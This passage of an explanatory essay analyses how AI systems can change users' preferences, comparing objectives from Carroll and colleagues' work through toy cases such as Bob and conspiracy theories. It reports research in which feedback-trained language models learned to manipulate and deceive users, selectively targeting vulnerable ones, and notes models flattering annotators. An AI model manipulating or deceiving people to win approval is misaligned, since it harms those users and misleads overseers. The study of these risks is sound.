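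*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) is probably the closest of these trials to a test of preferences. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before they started, they reported whether they would choose an AI, a human, both or neither to talk to about personal issues. The study concludes that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. The nine groups differed in the topic and in whether people typed or spoke, but all of them used ChatGPT. Comparing them can therefore show the effects of topic and voice, but not how preferences would have changed over four weeks without ChatGPT.

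Even in a randomised trial, some comparisons are not randomised. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who talked to a chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. If participants chose how long to talk, loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse.

### From opinions to preference dynamics

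Most of these outcomes are not reward functions. Velez and colleagues asked whether people agreed that the government should provide a basic income, which is an opinion about a policy. Suppose someone supports it because they want less poverty, and the chatbot persuades them that the payments would raise prices so much that the poor would gain nothing. Their opinion changes because a belief changed, but they still want the same things. Someone else might turn against the policy because they come to care less about poverty, while their beliefs about the economy stay the same. Only the second person's preferences have changed, but both would give the same survey answers.

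A trial could separate these cases by also measuring beliefs, for instance by asking what people think a basic income would do to prices and employment. Researchers could also correct any false claims afterwards and check whose opinions reverted, the same test that applied to Nora and her coffee. Questions about the outcomes themselves would help too, such as how much extra tax a person would accept for a given fall in poverty. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements, which are nearer to preferences but can also rest on beliefs about who gets hurt.

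A group average is also not enough to learn preference dynamics. The covert arguments moved people by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which could mean that everyone moved by 0.05 or that one person in twenty moved by a full point and the rest stayed where they were. The difference matters for the transition function because in the second case a few people may have entered a new cognitive state. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need several measurements of each person and an estimate of how much people's answers vary randomly from week to week.

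The assignments would also have to be different. Velez and colleagues assigned each person once, so they learned the average effect of an eight-week policy. Learning $P(\theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ would require the system to choose its actions at random repeatedly, and the researcher to record the person's situation and state of mind each time. One group should have no assistant, to give at least one version of natural evolution. Some people should also lose the assistant partway through and answer questions for months afterwards, to show which changes last.

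All this would take many more people. With 2,566 respondents, the standard error on the 1-point shift in support was 1.36 points. A trial of the same design would need about 19,000 respondents, 7.4 times as many, to cut the standard error to half a point, so that a 1-point effect would be twice its standard error. That is enough to estimate only the average effect of one action over everybody. Estimating the same effect separately for people in ten different cognitive states would take about 190,000.

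## If everything were known, which reward function should the system serve?

Suppose researchers had run enough of these trials to know every reward function a person could come to have, and exactly how each of the system's actions would affect which one they have. The system would still need a rule for choosing actions. That rule would have to specify whether to score actions by the reward function the person has now, one they used to have, or one they will have later.

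Carroll and colleagues show the problem with Bob, who uses a system that can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a believer by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural cognitive state, or goes back to it. His two reward functions score the actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
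| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Whichever state Bob is in, natural Bob's reward function scores ten steps of doing nothing at 100 and ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, while influenced Bob's scores doing nothing at −1,000 and conspiracy theories at 1,000.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because natural Bob's best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories and influenced Bob's is always to show them. More data about Bob would not help, since the table already contains everything there is to know about what he wants. Different scores alone would not make the situation ambiguous. If influenced Bob merely disliked conspiracy theories less than natural Bob does, both would still want the system to do nothing, so it could serve both.

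Most training methods maximise a sum of rewards. When the reward function can change, the sum has a gap in it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_{?}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

An objective specifies which cognitive state's reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on a few small examples. One example is Bob's case. Another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about Derek, who longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

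In the paper, each step as a poet is worth −10 to unhappy Derek. To complete the example, suppose that each such step is worth 10 to ambitious Derek, that every other step is worth 0 to both, and that encouragement takes effect one step later. If the encouragement stops, Derek gives up poetry and starts to long for it again. Over ten steps of constant encouragement, he is a poet for nine, which are worth 90 in total to ambitious Derek and −90 to unhappy Derek.

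### The person at the time, or at the end

The **real-time reward** objective scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Derek would be miserable as a poet, so under this objective the system should leave him alone, which scores 0 instead of −90.

For Bob, it recommends conspiracy theories. Natural Bob scores the first one at −100, but influenced Bob scores the rest at 100 each. Over $H$ steps, constant influence earns

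$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

and doing nothing earns $10H$. Doing nothing wins by 20 to 0 over two steps, but influence wins by 100 to 30 over three and by 800 to 100 over ten.

Someone might object that if natural Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then be choosing his score to win the contest, and influenced Bob could respond by raising his own. The two could keep making their scores more extreme forever.

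The real-time objective can even favour actions that score worse than doing nothing under every one of the person's reward functions. In another of the paper's examples, a person starts with a reward function that gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence. Influence moves them to one that gives 25 to doing nothing and 20 to influence. Both functions give doing nothing the higher reward at every step. But over ten steps, constant inaction totals only 50 under the real-time objective, while nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 185, because the second function gives higher rewards to both actions.

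Defending this result on the grounds that the influenced person is happier assumes that a score of 20 from one cognitive state means more than a score of 5 from another, and that a person's good is the sum of their scores over time. Carroll and colleagues, who point out that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions, think the system should instead respect the person's unanimous judgement.

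The **final reward** objective scores every step by the reward function the person has at the end. This is attractive because people often understand their choices better in hindsight, but it gives the system even more freedom to influence them. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories through the last step, each step scores 100 under influenced Bob's reward function, compared with 10 under natural Bob's if the system does nothing throughout. Influencing Bob therefore scores higher even over a single step, because the objective never counts natural Bob's objection.

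The recommendation for Derek is stranger. The assistant should encourage him for nine steps and do nothing on the tenth. He is a poet for nine steps, but by the end he has given up poetry and longs for it again, so he scores those nine steps at 90. If the assistant had kept encouraging him to the end, he would have been unhappy and scored them at −90.

### The person as they were

The **initial reward** objective scores every step by the reward function the person has at the start. It seems to remove any reason to influence people, since later changes in what they want don't affect the score. If Bob starts in his natural state, doing nothing is optimal under this objective.

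If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it recommends showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his natural state halfway through, he would score each conspiracy theory at −100, but the system would still score it at 100 and would turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term for the danger that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place. An assistant that learned Alice's reward function while she was worried about her health would likewise keep refusing to give her burgers, even if she later changed her mind sincerely and after careful thought.

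Lock-in can also lead a system to restrict what a person tries. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who enjoys delivering plates and is indifferent to delivering onions. Doing either task makes the player like it more. While passing through the kitchen, the player notices that dropping an onion into a pot would help the team and take almost no effort. But one onion would move the player halfway to preferring onions, and a player who liked onions would deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves the player's initial reward function therefore has a reason to block the way to the pot.

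Periodically relearning the reward function does not necessarily help, because a person who has been locked in may sincerely ask for more of the same. In Derek's case, relearning at every step causes a different problem. The assistant would encourage ambitious Derek, leave him alone once he became an unhappy poet, and encourage him again as soon as his ambition returned.

If the assistant never relearns, it encourages Derek at every step, for a score of 90 by his initial reward function. This shows that an objective can leave out a person's future wants and still give the system a reason to change them, because the person may be able to get what they want now only after they stop wanting it. The objective also puts no limit on how unhappy the person becomes. If unhappy Derek scored each step as a poet at −1,000, the assistant would still encourage him at every step.

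The **natural-shift reward** objective is meant to avoid lock-in by changing the reward function used for scoring as the person would have changed without the system. It scores each step with all the reward functions the person might have, each weighted by the probability that they would have it at that step without the system's influence. A teenager's assistant could then serve adult tastes as the teenager grew up.

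Without the system, Bob would stay natural and Derek would stay ambitious. Under the natural-shift objective, as under the initial one, the system should therefore do nothing for Bob and encourage Derek. A system with this objective also doesn't try to improve on how people would change on their own. If someone would have become steadily more bitter without it, the system serves the bitter person's reward function, even if it could have helped them become less bitter.

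### Forbidding influence

A designer could instead prohibit any influence on the person's reward functions. The **constrained real-time reward** objective maximises real-time reward only over policies under which those functions evolve exactly as they would have without the system. The optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing in both Bob's and Derek's cases.

The constraint rules out help as well as harm. In the earlier example, worried Alice had a 10% chance of relaxing about food if the assistant did nothing and a 5% chance if it reminded her of her diet. A reminder would therefore violate the constraint, even though she had asked for help with her diet. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

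Under the **myopic reward** objective, the system picks the action that scores highest at each step by the person's current reward function, and ignores everything that follows. The system can still influence the person, but the objective is meant to remove the incentive, since a system that doesn't look ahead can't plan to make someone easier to please.

It would leave natural Bob alone but keep showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues list encouragement as the recommendation for Derek. With the numbers above, encouragement ties with doing nothing, because it makes no difference until the next step. When policies tie in their comparison of the objectives, they list the one that seems least desirable.

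### Longer and shorter horizons

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards, and myopia is the extreme case of a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward functions evolve differently than they would if the system did nothing. They identify three effects of the horizon on this incentive, not all in the same direction.

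First, some kinds of influence take time. If it takes twenty conversations to change someone's mind, a system trained to maximize reward over only the next ten cannot learn in training that doing so would increase its reward.

Second, influence often lowers the total reward at first, and the system needs time to make up the loss. With Bob, the first conspiracy theory loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later one gains 90. Suppose influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories a score of only 11, so that each later step gained a single point. Influence would still give the higher total from the 112th step. If natural Bob scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000,000 and influenced Bob kept his original scores, influence would give the higher total from step 11,113. Bob's objections can only delay the point at which this happens.

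Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the real-time objective. It covers situations with two reward functions and no chance events, where only the system's action can move the person from the first reward function to the second, and nothing can move them back. If some policy earns a higher average score per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, then over a long enough horizon every best policy makes the change. This is because the score lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every step. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who can change back, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

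Third, a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. Suppose a user scores a clickbait article at 8 and an ordinary one at 5, but clickbait disappoints them so much that they score the next article at 1, whatever it is. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait, while one that plans two steps ahead starts with an ordinary article, since 5 + 8 is more than 8 + 1. If it replans at every step, it keeps choosing ordinary articles. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted.

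No horizon is therefore safe against every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence is best whenever the horizon has an odd number of steps and worst whenever it has an even number. They don't expect to see this in practice, but it shows that neither longer nor shorter horizons are always better.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks, because one that seems myopic can end up acting as if it plans ahead. Suppose a recommender never plans a sequence of videos and always picks the one that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The length of a session depends on what it recommends later. Each time the platform retrains the recommender on sessions that the recommender produced, its predictions reflect its latest behaviour, and its choices improve on that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate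 enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning ahead over the whole session. They add that real platforms have changing users and imperfect predictions, which may weaken the effect.

### Naming one self as the judge

The **privileged reward** objective scores every step by one reward function that the designer has chosen as correct. For Bob, most people would choose the natural reward function, and the system would then do nothing. For Derek, the system would encourage him if the designer chose the ambitious reward function and leave him alone if the designer chose the unhappy one. The objective works only as well as the designer's choice, so the whole problem becomes how to choose the reward function.

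Carroll and colleagues argue that there may be no formula that can choose which reward function to serve, given the reward functions and their dynamics. They use the earlier example of Diana and her AI personal trainer. When Diana is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while when she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the nudges stop, she becomes tired again.

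Diana's case has the same numbers and dynamics as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Any formula that uses only them has to treat Bob and Diana alike. If the system should leave Bob alone but should nudge Diana, no such formula gives the right answer for both.

The argument depends on that condition, and Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, because nudging someone who doesn't want it can be paternalistic. But readers can accept the main point without being certain about her. Most people are confident about Bob because they know what conspiracy theories are and how they spread, and his reward functions don't contain that information. A designer who knew that a system would serve only Bob or Diana could write a suitable rule for each. But a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody could write a separate rule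 for every case.

### A policy that no self rejects

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own that avoids choosing among a person's selves. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

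Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of the policy when a single reward function, $R_\theta$, is applied at every step. A policy meets the **ParetoUD** objective if it passes this test and no other passing policy scores higher under at least one reward function and no lower under the rest.

The rule allows the system to influence a person as long as no self the person could become would prefer that the system had done nothing. It does not compare scores between selves, so it does not matter if one self scores everything higher. Pettigrew had proposed a similar test for nudges, under which the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. He was responding to a weaker test that required only approval afterwards, which a nudge could pass by manipulating the person into approving.

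ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits encouraging either career, but it doesn't determine which one.

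It permits only inaction for Bob. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory 110 points below doing nothing, so he rejects any policy with even a small chance of showing him one. Unhappy Derek rejects encouragement in the same way.

The rule rejects any policy that is unacceptable under even one reward function, so it becomes stricter as the number of possible selves grows. Suppose some helpful policy has a 95% chance of being acceptable under each reward function, independently of the others. The policy passes 90% of the time with two reward functions, 36% with 20, and 0.6% with 100. Real selves would agree more often than independent ones, but a full model of a person might include thousands of selves.

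The rule also gives a veto to selves who will never exist, because $\Theta$ includes every reachable cognitive state. If an assistant could, through months of deliberate effort, turn Alice into someone who resents all advice about food, that possible Alice has a veto over whether it may help her today. A more persuasive assistant could produce more such selves, so ParetoUD permits it to help people in fewer ways.

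Kanwal and Tran conclude that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings and that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality". They propose that a system should maximise its estimate of the person's well-being within limits on its influence. One limits how much conflict the system may create between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. Another limits how much the person would regret what happened, judged by their final preferences.

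Limits of this kind allow more than ParetoUD does, but somebody has to set them. The limit on regret also has the same weakness as the final reward objective. After ten steps of conspiracy theories, influenced Bob has no regrets, so the limit would not protect him. Kanwal and Tran also want separate protection against manipulation, and Bob would have to rely on that alone.

### Comparing the verdicts

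The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious. Carroll and colleagues' verdict on each recommendation is in brackets.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories (undesirable) | Leave him alone (desirable) |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories (undesirable) | Encourage him until the last step (undesirable) |
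| Initial | Do nothing (desirable) | Encourage him (undesirable) |
| Natural-shift | Do nothing (desirable) | Encourage him (undesirable) |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing (desirable) | Leave him alone (desirable) |
| Myopic | Do nothing (desirable) | Encourage him (undesirable) |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing (desirable) | Leave him alone (desirable) |

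Apart from the privileged objective, whose result depends on the designer's choice, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD match these verdicts in both cases. They recommend inaction each time, so a system that was switched off would have done equally well.

Carroll and colleagues warn readers not to treat these verdicts, which are their own moral judgements, as ground truth. The verdict about Derek is easy to dispute. Someone who thinks a life spent on one's greatest ambition is better than a comfortable one could judge encouragement to be desirable, and the initial and natural-shift objectives would then get both cases right.

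The examples are also toy cases, with two or three actions, a few cognitive states and numbers that the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. Different numbers can give different recommendations. If influenced Bob scored every step at −100, the real-time objective would never recommend influencing him. One counterexample proves that an objective can go wrong, which is all that Carroll and colleagues claim for their examples. We can't tell from the examples how often the objective would go wrong with real people.

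The eight failures do not prove that every possible objective fails. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggest one that is not among the eight. They consider an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes, and propose scoring it at regular intervals as though each friend at each interval were a separate individual, or self. Multiplying the scores favours balance, since scores of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while 9 and 1 give only 9. Applied to one person whose preferences change, this would stop a system from sacrificing one self entirely to another. But the system could still influence which selves came to exist, and a self who was easy to please would raise the product.

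### How closely current training matches the objectives

Carroll and colleagues also ask which of these objectives existing training methods resemble. The clearest match they find is between real-time reward and recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, because each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. Most recommenders in use at the time of the paper instead optimised only the next response, which is closer to the myopic objective.

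They match inverse reinforcement learning to initial reward, as long as giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person. A therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start would fall in the same group. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy thought patterns at first, the chatbot might encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify, because it can resemble either final reward or myopic reward depending on what counts as a step. Annotators usually compare replies after reading them in full. If each word is a step, the training resembles final reward, because the annotator's opinion may change as they read and they judge the reply from the cognitive state they end up in. On this view, a model that flatters annotators or hides information from them is influencing its judge. If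 each whole reply is a step, the same training resembles myopic reward, because the model is rewarded only for its next reply.

When users give feedback also matters. If they rated every reply in a long conversation and the developers trained a model to maximise the total, the result would resemble real-time reward. If they gave only one rating at the end, the result would resemble final reward.

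Carroll and colleagues describe these matches as informal. The matches assume that the system can work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that different people change in the same way, and that training covers all the relevant states. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward function is a blend of many people in many states of mind. The closest objective would then be privileged reward, with a chosen self that matches no actual person. Annotators also often judge conversations they took no part in, so training gives a model a direct incentive to influence the annotators, who may not want the same things as its eventual users.

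Later experiments with language models provide some evidence that training on people's approval can produce harmful influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked 100 random conversations, each with a different user, would expect to find about two with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show how many real people would be vulnerable, but it shows that a model can learn to treat people differently according to how easily it can win their approval.

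## Could a better account of what the person wants remove the difficulty?

Bob's two reward functions may conflict only because they describe his wants poorly, and a better description might make it obvious what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues doubt this. Even assuming full knowledge of a person's stated preferences and of how these change, they find that "there seems to be no neat resolution". They conclude that the difficulty is inherent to preference change and does not come from uncertainty.

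This difficulty is separate from how hard changing preferences are to learn. A person's preferences could be very hard to learn without raising it, if the same policy is best under all their reward functions.

One could reply, however, that Bob's stated preferences might conflict while something behind them does not. Carroll and colleagues define a reward function as whatever the best available method would infer, mistakes included.

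### One reward function with more inputs

One could treat Bob's cognitive state, $\theta_t$, as part of the situation. The state becomes $\dot{s}_t = (s_t, \theta_t)$, and one fixed function, $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$, scores every step. Bob's reward function then never changes, and his cognitive state is a changing input to it, like the temperature for a thermostat.

Somebody still has to decide what numbers the function returns. When the system shows natural Bob his first conspiracy theory, he is natural before the step and influenced after it, and the function has both facts as inputs. Here are four ways to fill in the numbers, with totals over ten steps if Bob starts out natural:

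| Whose score the single function uses | Ten conspiracy theories | Ten steps of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is before each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is after each step | 1,000 | 100 |
| Natural Bob throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Each row is a single, unchanging reward function on the enlarged state. The first row is the real-time objective, and a designer who uses it because it seems the obvious reading has not justified that choice. A designer who considers all four rows possible still has to choose one.

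Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the same point in general. Let $U(\xi)$ be any rule that gives a number to a complete course of events $\xi$. There is always an ordinary MDP in which a policy is best exactly when it is best by $U$ in the original DR-MDP. To build it, let each state contain the whole history so far:

$$\dot{s}_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, \theta_t)$$

The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when it is $U(\xi)$. The total reward for any course of events is then $U(\xi)$, so both problems rank all policies the same way. But the new model is much larger. Bob's ten-step example grows from two states to 1,023 because every possible sequence of past actions needs its own state. Some rules need less memory, and for the real-time objective the current cognitive state is enough.

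So a designer can always turn changing reward functions into a fixed one, but must first choose $U$. The construction works equally well for a rule that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and one that leaves him alone, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

### What the person would want if they knew more

Perhaps Bob has a true reward function but reports it badly when he is tired, misled or upset. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything, is one version of this idea. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, described such an observer as also imaginative, impartial and calm. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but it can also be applied to one person.

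This could well settle Bob's case. If influenced Bob believes the conspiracy theories because he has heard false claims, he would presumably agree with natural Bob once he knew the facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats such informed preferences as a partial solution. They can cover changes that happen because someone learns about the world, discovers what they enjoy or thinks harder about what they value.

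These accounts don't settle Derek's case, because neither version of him is missing a fact. Ambitious Derek already knows that poetry won't make him happy, and unhappy Derek may fully remember his ambition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this genuine value change, and argues that when values shift through drift, deliberate effort or transformation, the later values need not be more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

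An idealised Derek also has to be based on a particular version of Derek. Ambitious Derek might wish he were braver, and unhappy Derek might wish he were content with less. If we imagine each becoming more like the person he wishes to be, we could end up with two ideal observers who disagree. Carroll and colleagues consider something like this possibility, in which each cognitive state has its own true reward function and no single one underlies them all.

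Their main objection to a true reward function, though, is that nobody could learn what it is. A learning method would need a correct account of every human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot supply one. The alternative is to put the person into an ideal state of mind and ask, which is impossible because it would require making Derek omniscient.

This is a good reason not to build a system that depends on finding the true reward function, but it is weak support for the claim that the difficulty is inherent. If Derek had a true reward function that we couldn't discover, our problem would be uncertainty. To show that the difficulty is inherent, Carroll and colleagues would have to prove that no such function exists, or that deciding which idealised Derek counts is itself a value judgement. They say the function's existence is questionable, and Derek's case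 makes the second possibility plausible, but this proves neither claim.

People can easily assume that a true preference exists without noticing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes from the DR-MDP work the idea that alignment has failed when a system earns reward for acting against a user's true preferences. But a DR-MDP contains only a family of reward functions, none of which is designated as the true one.

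Economists sometimes add the label themselves. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) separates the utility people act on from the criterion an economist uses to judge how well off they are. An economist may take long-run utility as the standard and count it as a mistake when people act on short-run utility instead. That seems right for the heroin user in the earlier example, who knew he was doing something disastrous. It is less helpful for Derek, because it isn't clear whether his long-run utility lies in his ambition or in his daily contentment.

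### Adding up how things feel at the time

Someone might answer that Derek's ambition matters only if it makes his life feel better, so a system should add up how good each moment is for the person living through it. This is a direct defence of the real-time objective, which assumes that scores from different selves are comparable.

We cannot tell from choices whether they are, because the zero point of a reward learned from choices is arbitrary. Suppose we lower both of influenced Bob's scores by 200, to −100 for conspiracy theories and −300 for doing nothing. He would make the same choices, because the gap is still 200. But ten steps of conspiracy theories would now total −1,000 instead of 800, while doing nothing would still total 100 and so score higher. The real-time objective's recommendation therefore depends on the zero point, which we cannot learn from Bob's choices.

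Asking each Bob how good he feels compared with some neutral point would not end the contest between them if their answers determined what the system does. Each Bob could keep exaggerating his score to outweigh the other's, which Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting. Over ten steps, natural Bob could prevent the influence by lowering his score for the first conspiracy theory from −100 to below −800. If influenced Bob then raised his own score from 100 to 1,000, natural Bob would have to go below −8,900.

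This regress is a problem for anyone who relies on reports, but it doesn't prove there is no common scale. If researchers could measure happiness without asking, neither Bob could exaggerate, and knowing more would settle how the scores compare.

Without such a measurement, a designer could put the scores on a common scale by convention. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats one person at different times as a group of selves with conflicting interests, and normalises each self's utility by the best and worst available alternatives. If the best counts as 1 and the worst as 0, neither Bob can gain by making his scores more extreme. But if the system shows $k$ conspiracy theories in ten steps, natural Bob's normalised total is $1 - k/10$ and influenced Bob's is $k/10$. These always add up to 1, so every policy ties.

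Adding an option that nobody wants breaks the tie. Suppose the system could also show violent videos, which natural Bob scores at −1,000 a step and influenced Bob at −100. Ten conspiracy theories are no longer natural Bob's worst outcome, so their normalised score for him rises from 0 to 0.89. Adding influenced Bob's score of 1 gives a total of 1.89, while doing nothing still gets 1. Under this scoring, the system should now show Bob conspiracy theories because a worse option was available.

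*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* also shows that a person's present and future selves can conflict even when their tastes stay the same. Suppose Alice always likes dinner equally but values it 10% less for each year she has to wait. Today, she ranks tonight's dinner above one next year. Next year's Alice would agree with that ranking only if she valued last year's dinner above the one in front of her.

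Even with a common scale, it isn't obvious that a good life is one with high total well-being. *How Group Lives Go Well* (2025) compares two versions of the life of Jack, who wants to specialise in treating substance abuse. In one, he has gone through substance abuse himself. His total well-being is lower in that version, but his life may still go better overall because that experience serves his goal. Someone who judges a life only by adding up its moments would disagree, and measuring Jack's well-being at each moment more precisely would not settle the disagreement.

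### Giving each self a weight

Philosophers have argued about choices of this kind for decades. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Derek Parfit considered the idea of caring about one's whole life timelessly, from no particular moment within it. He concluded that people can't do this in practice, because they always judge from some point in time. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul went further and questioned whether anyone can choose rationally when the choice will change the standards they judge it by.

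Richard Pettigrew replied in 2019 that people can, if they take a weighted average of what their different selves value. With Bob's original scores over ten steps, and weight $w$ on natural Bob, doing nothing beats constant conspiracy theories when

$$100w - 1{,}000(1 - w) > -1{,}000w + 1{,}000(1 - w)$$

This holds when $w$ is above about 0.65. An average therefore gives an answer only after somebody has decided whether natural Bob should get two thirds of the weight or half.

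Letting the weights follow the person can also make an assistant's plans inconsistent. An assistant that always gives 80% of the weight to Derek's present self would start and stop encouraging him in the same cycle as one that relearned his reward function at every step. Carroll and colleagues warn that even reasonable weights can have this effect if the decision-maker reassesses them at every step. They also ask how anyone could separate the weights from the scores. When natural Bob gives conspiracy theories −100, he has presumably already considered that he might one day be a happy believer.

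*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what unites them. Derek may see his unhappiness as part of a life he chose, not as a harm that one stranger did to another.

### What the numbers leave out

Carroll and colleagues used Bob and Diana, the user of the AI personal trainer, to argue that a formula based only on reward functions and their dynamics may not give the right answer for both. One possible reply is that the model is incomplete, and that a fuller one would include the facts that conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is usually good for people.

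Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument partly depends on leaving such things out. They answer that it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant, and that two situations that call for opposite verdicts could plausibly produce the same learned rewards. Both answers are persuasive as warnings to engineers about what they can manage in practice, but the claim was about what would remain unsettled even with full knowledge.

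The most important omission is probably how each change came about. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which is about the interests of AI systems, compares two histories. In one, a project succeeds and the system then changes its goals with full information. In the other, a project fails and somebody directly erases the system's objection. The system could approve equally afterwards in both cases, so a model that recorded only its approval would treat the two histories alike.

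Suppose we add a variable $c$ to the human model, with $c = 1$ if the person changed because of false claims and $c = 0$ otherwise. Bob and Diana now have different values of $c$, and the designer can write a rule that ignores any approval that comes with $c = 1$. The data supply the value of $c$ but not the rule. Most people would accept the rule, so one more fact and one widely shared value make Bob's case fairly easy. But influenced Bob might reject it, saying that he doesn't care how he came to see the truth.

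Researchers already apply rules of this kind to real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted someone's values. The criteria exclude cases where the chatbot helped the user articulate values they already held, where the user's values shifted after it corrected a factual mistake, or where the user's doubts came from friends, therapy or religion. They show that people can state usable standards, but whoever applies them still has to distinguish "genuine learning" from "inappropriate adoption", which requires judging which ways of changing are acceptable.

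The cause of a change can matter even when no system is trying to influence anyone. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some people who gave moral judgements over several sessions became more predictable and relied on fewer features of each case. A designer might prefer their earlier answers if they had stopped considering all the information, but the later answers would be better if they had worked out what they thought. Knowing which happened would greatly help the designer decide which answers to use.

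Such a discovery seems unlikely to help in Derek's case. Even if we suppose that his assistant told him nothing false, that he understood what poetry would do to him, and that the model records every conversation, his two selves still disagree about whether it was worth it.

### Asking people how they want to change

A system could also ask people what they want to want. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes and wish they didn't. Preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences, and a DR-MDP can express them only indirectly, through the scores for the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one reward function to another.

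A better account of what Diana wants could resolve her case. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Suppose she also wants to be an energetic person, and each step that leaves her energised is worth an extra $m$ in either state. A nudge is then worth $m - 100$ to tired Diana. If $m$ is more than 110, she wants the nudge even when tired, so both of her selves favour nudging and the ambiguity disappears. If $m$ is 50, she wishes she were energetic but would still rather the trainer left her alone. The size of $m$ is a fact about Diana, so a better account of what she wants could include it.

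It worked because both Dianas had the same meta-preference. But natural Bob may want to stay as he is, while influenced Bob is glad he changed. We could ask each of them what he wants to want to want, but they could disagree about that too. The economist David George answered this regress by arguing that a person's first-order preferences usually change without a matching change in their second-order ones. That may be true of smokers, but an AI system that talks to somebody every day might change both.

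Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" for something slightly different, namely limits on how a system may change a person. Besides the limits on inner conflict and regret described earlier, they propose three:

- **Bounded influence:** the system must not move preferences too far, or too fast, from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
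- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence compares the average cognitive state under the system's policy $\pi$ with the average under the baseline $\pi_0$, using some measure of distance $d$:

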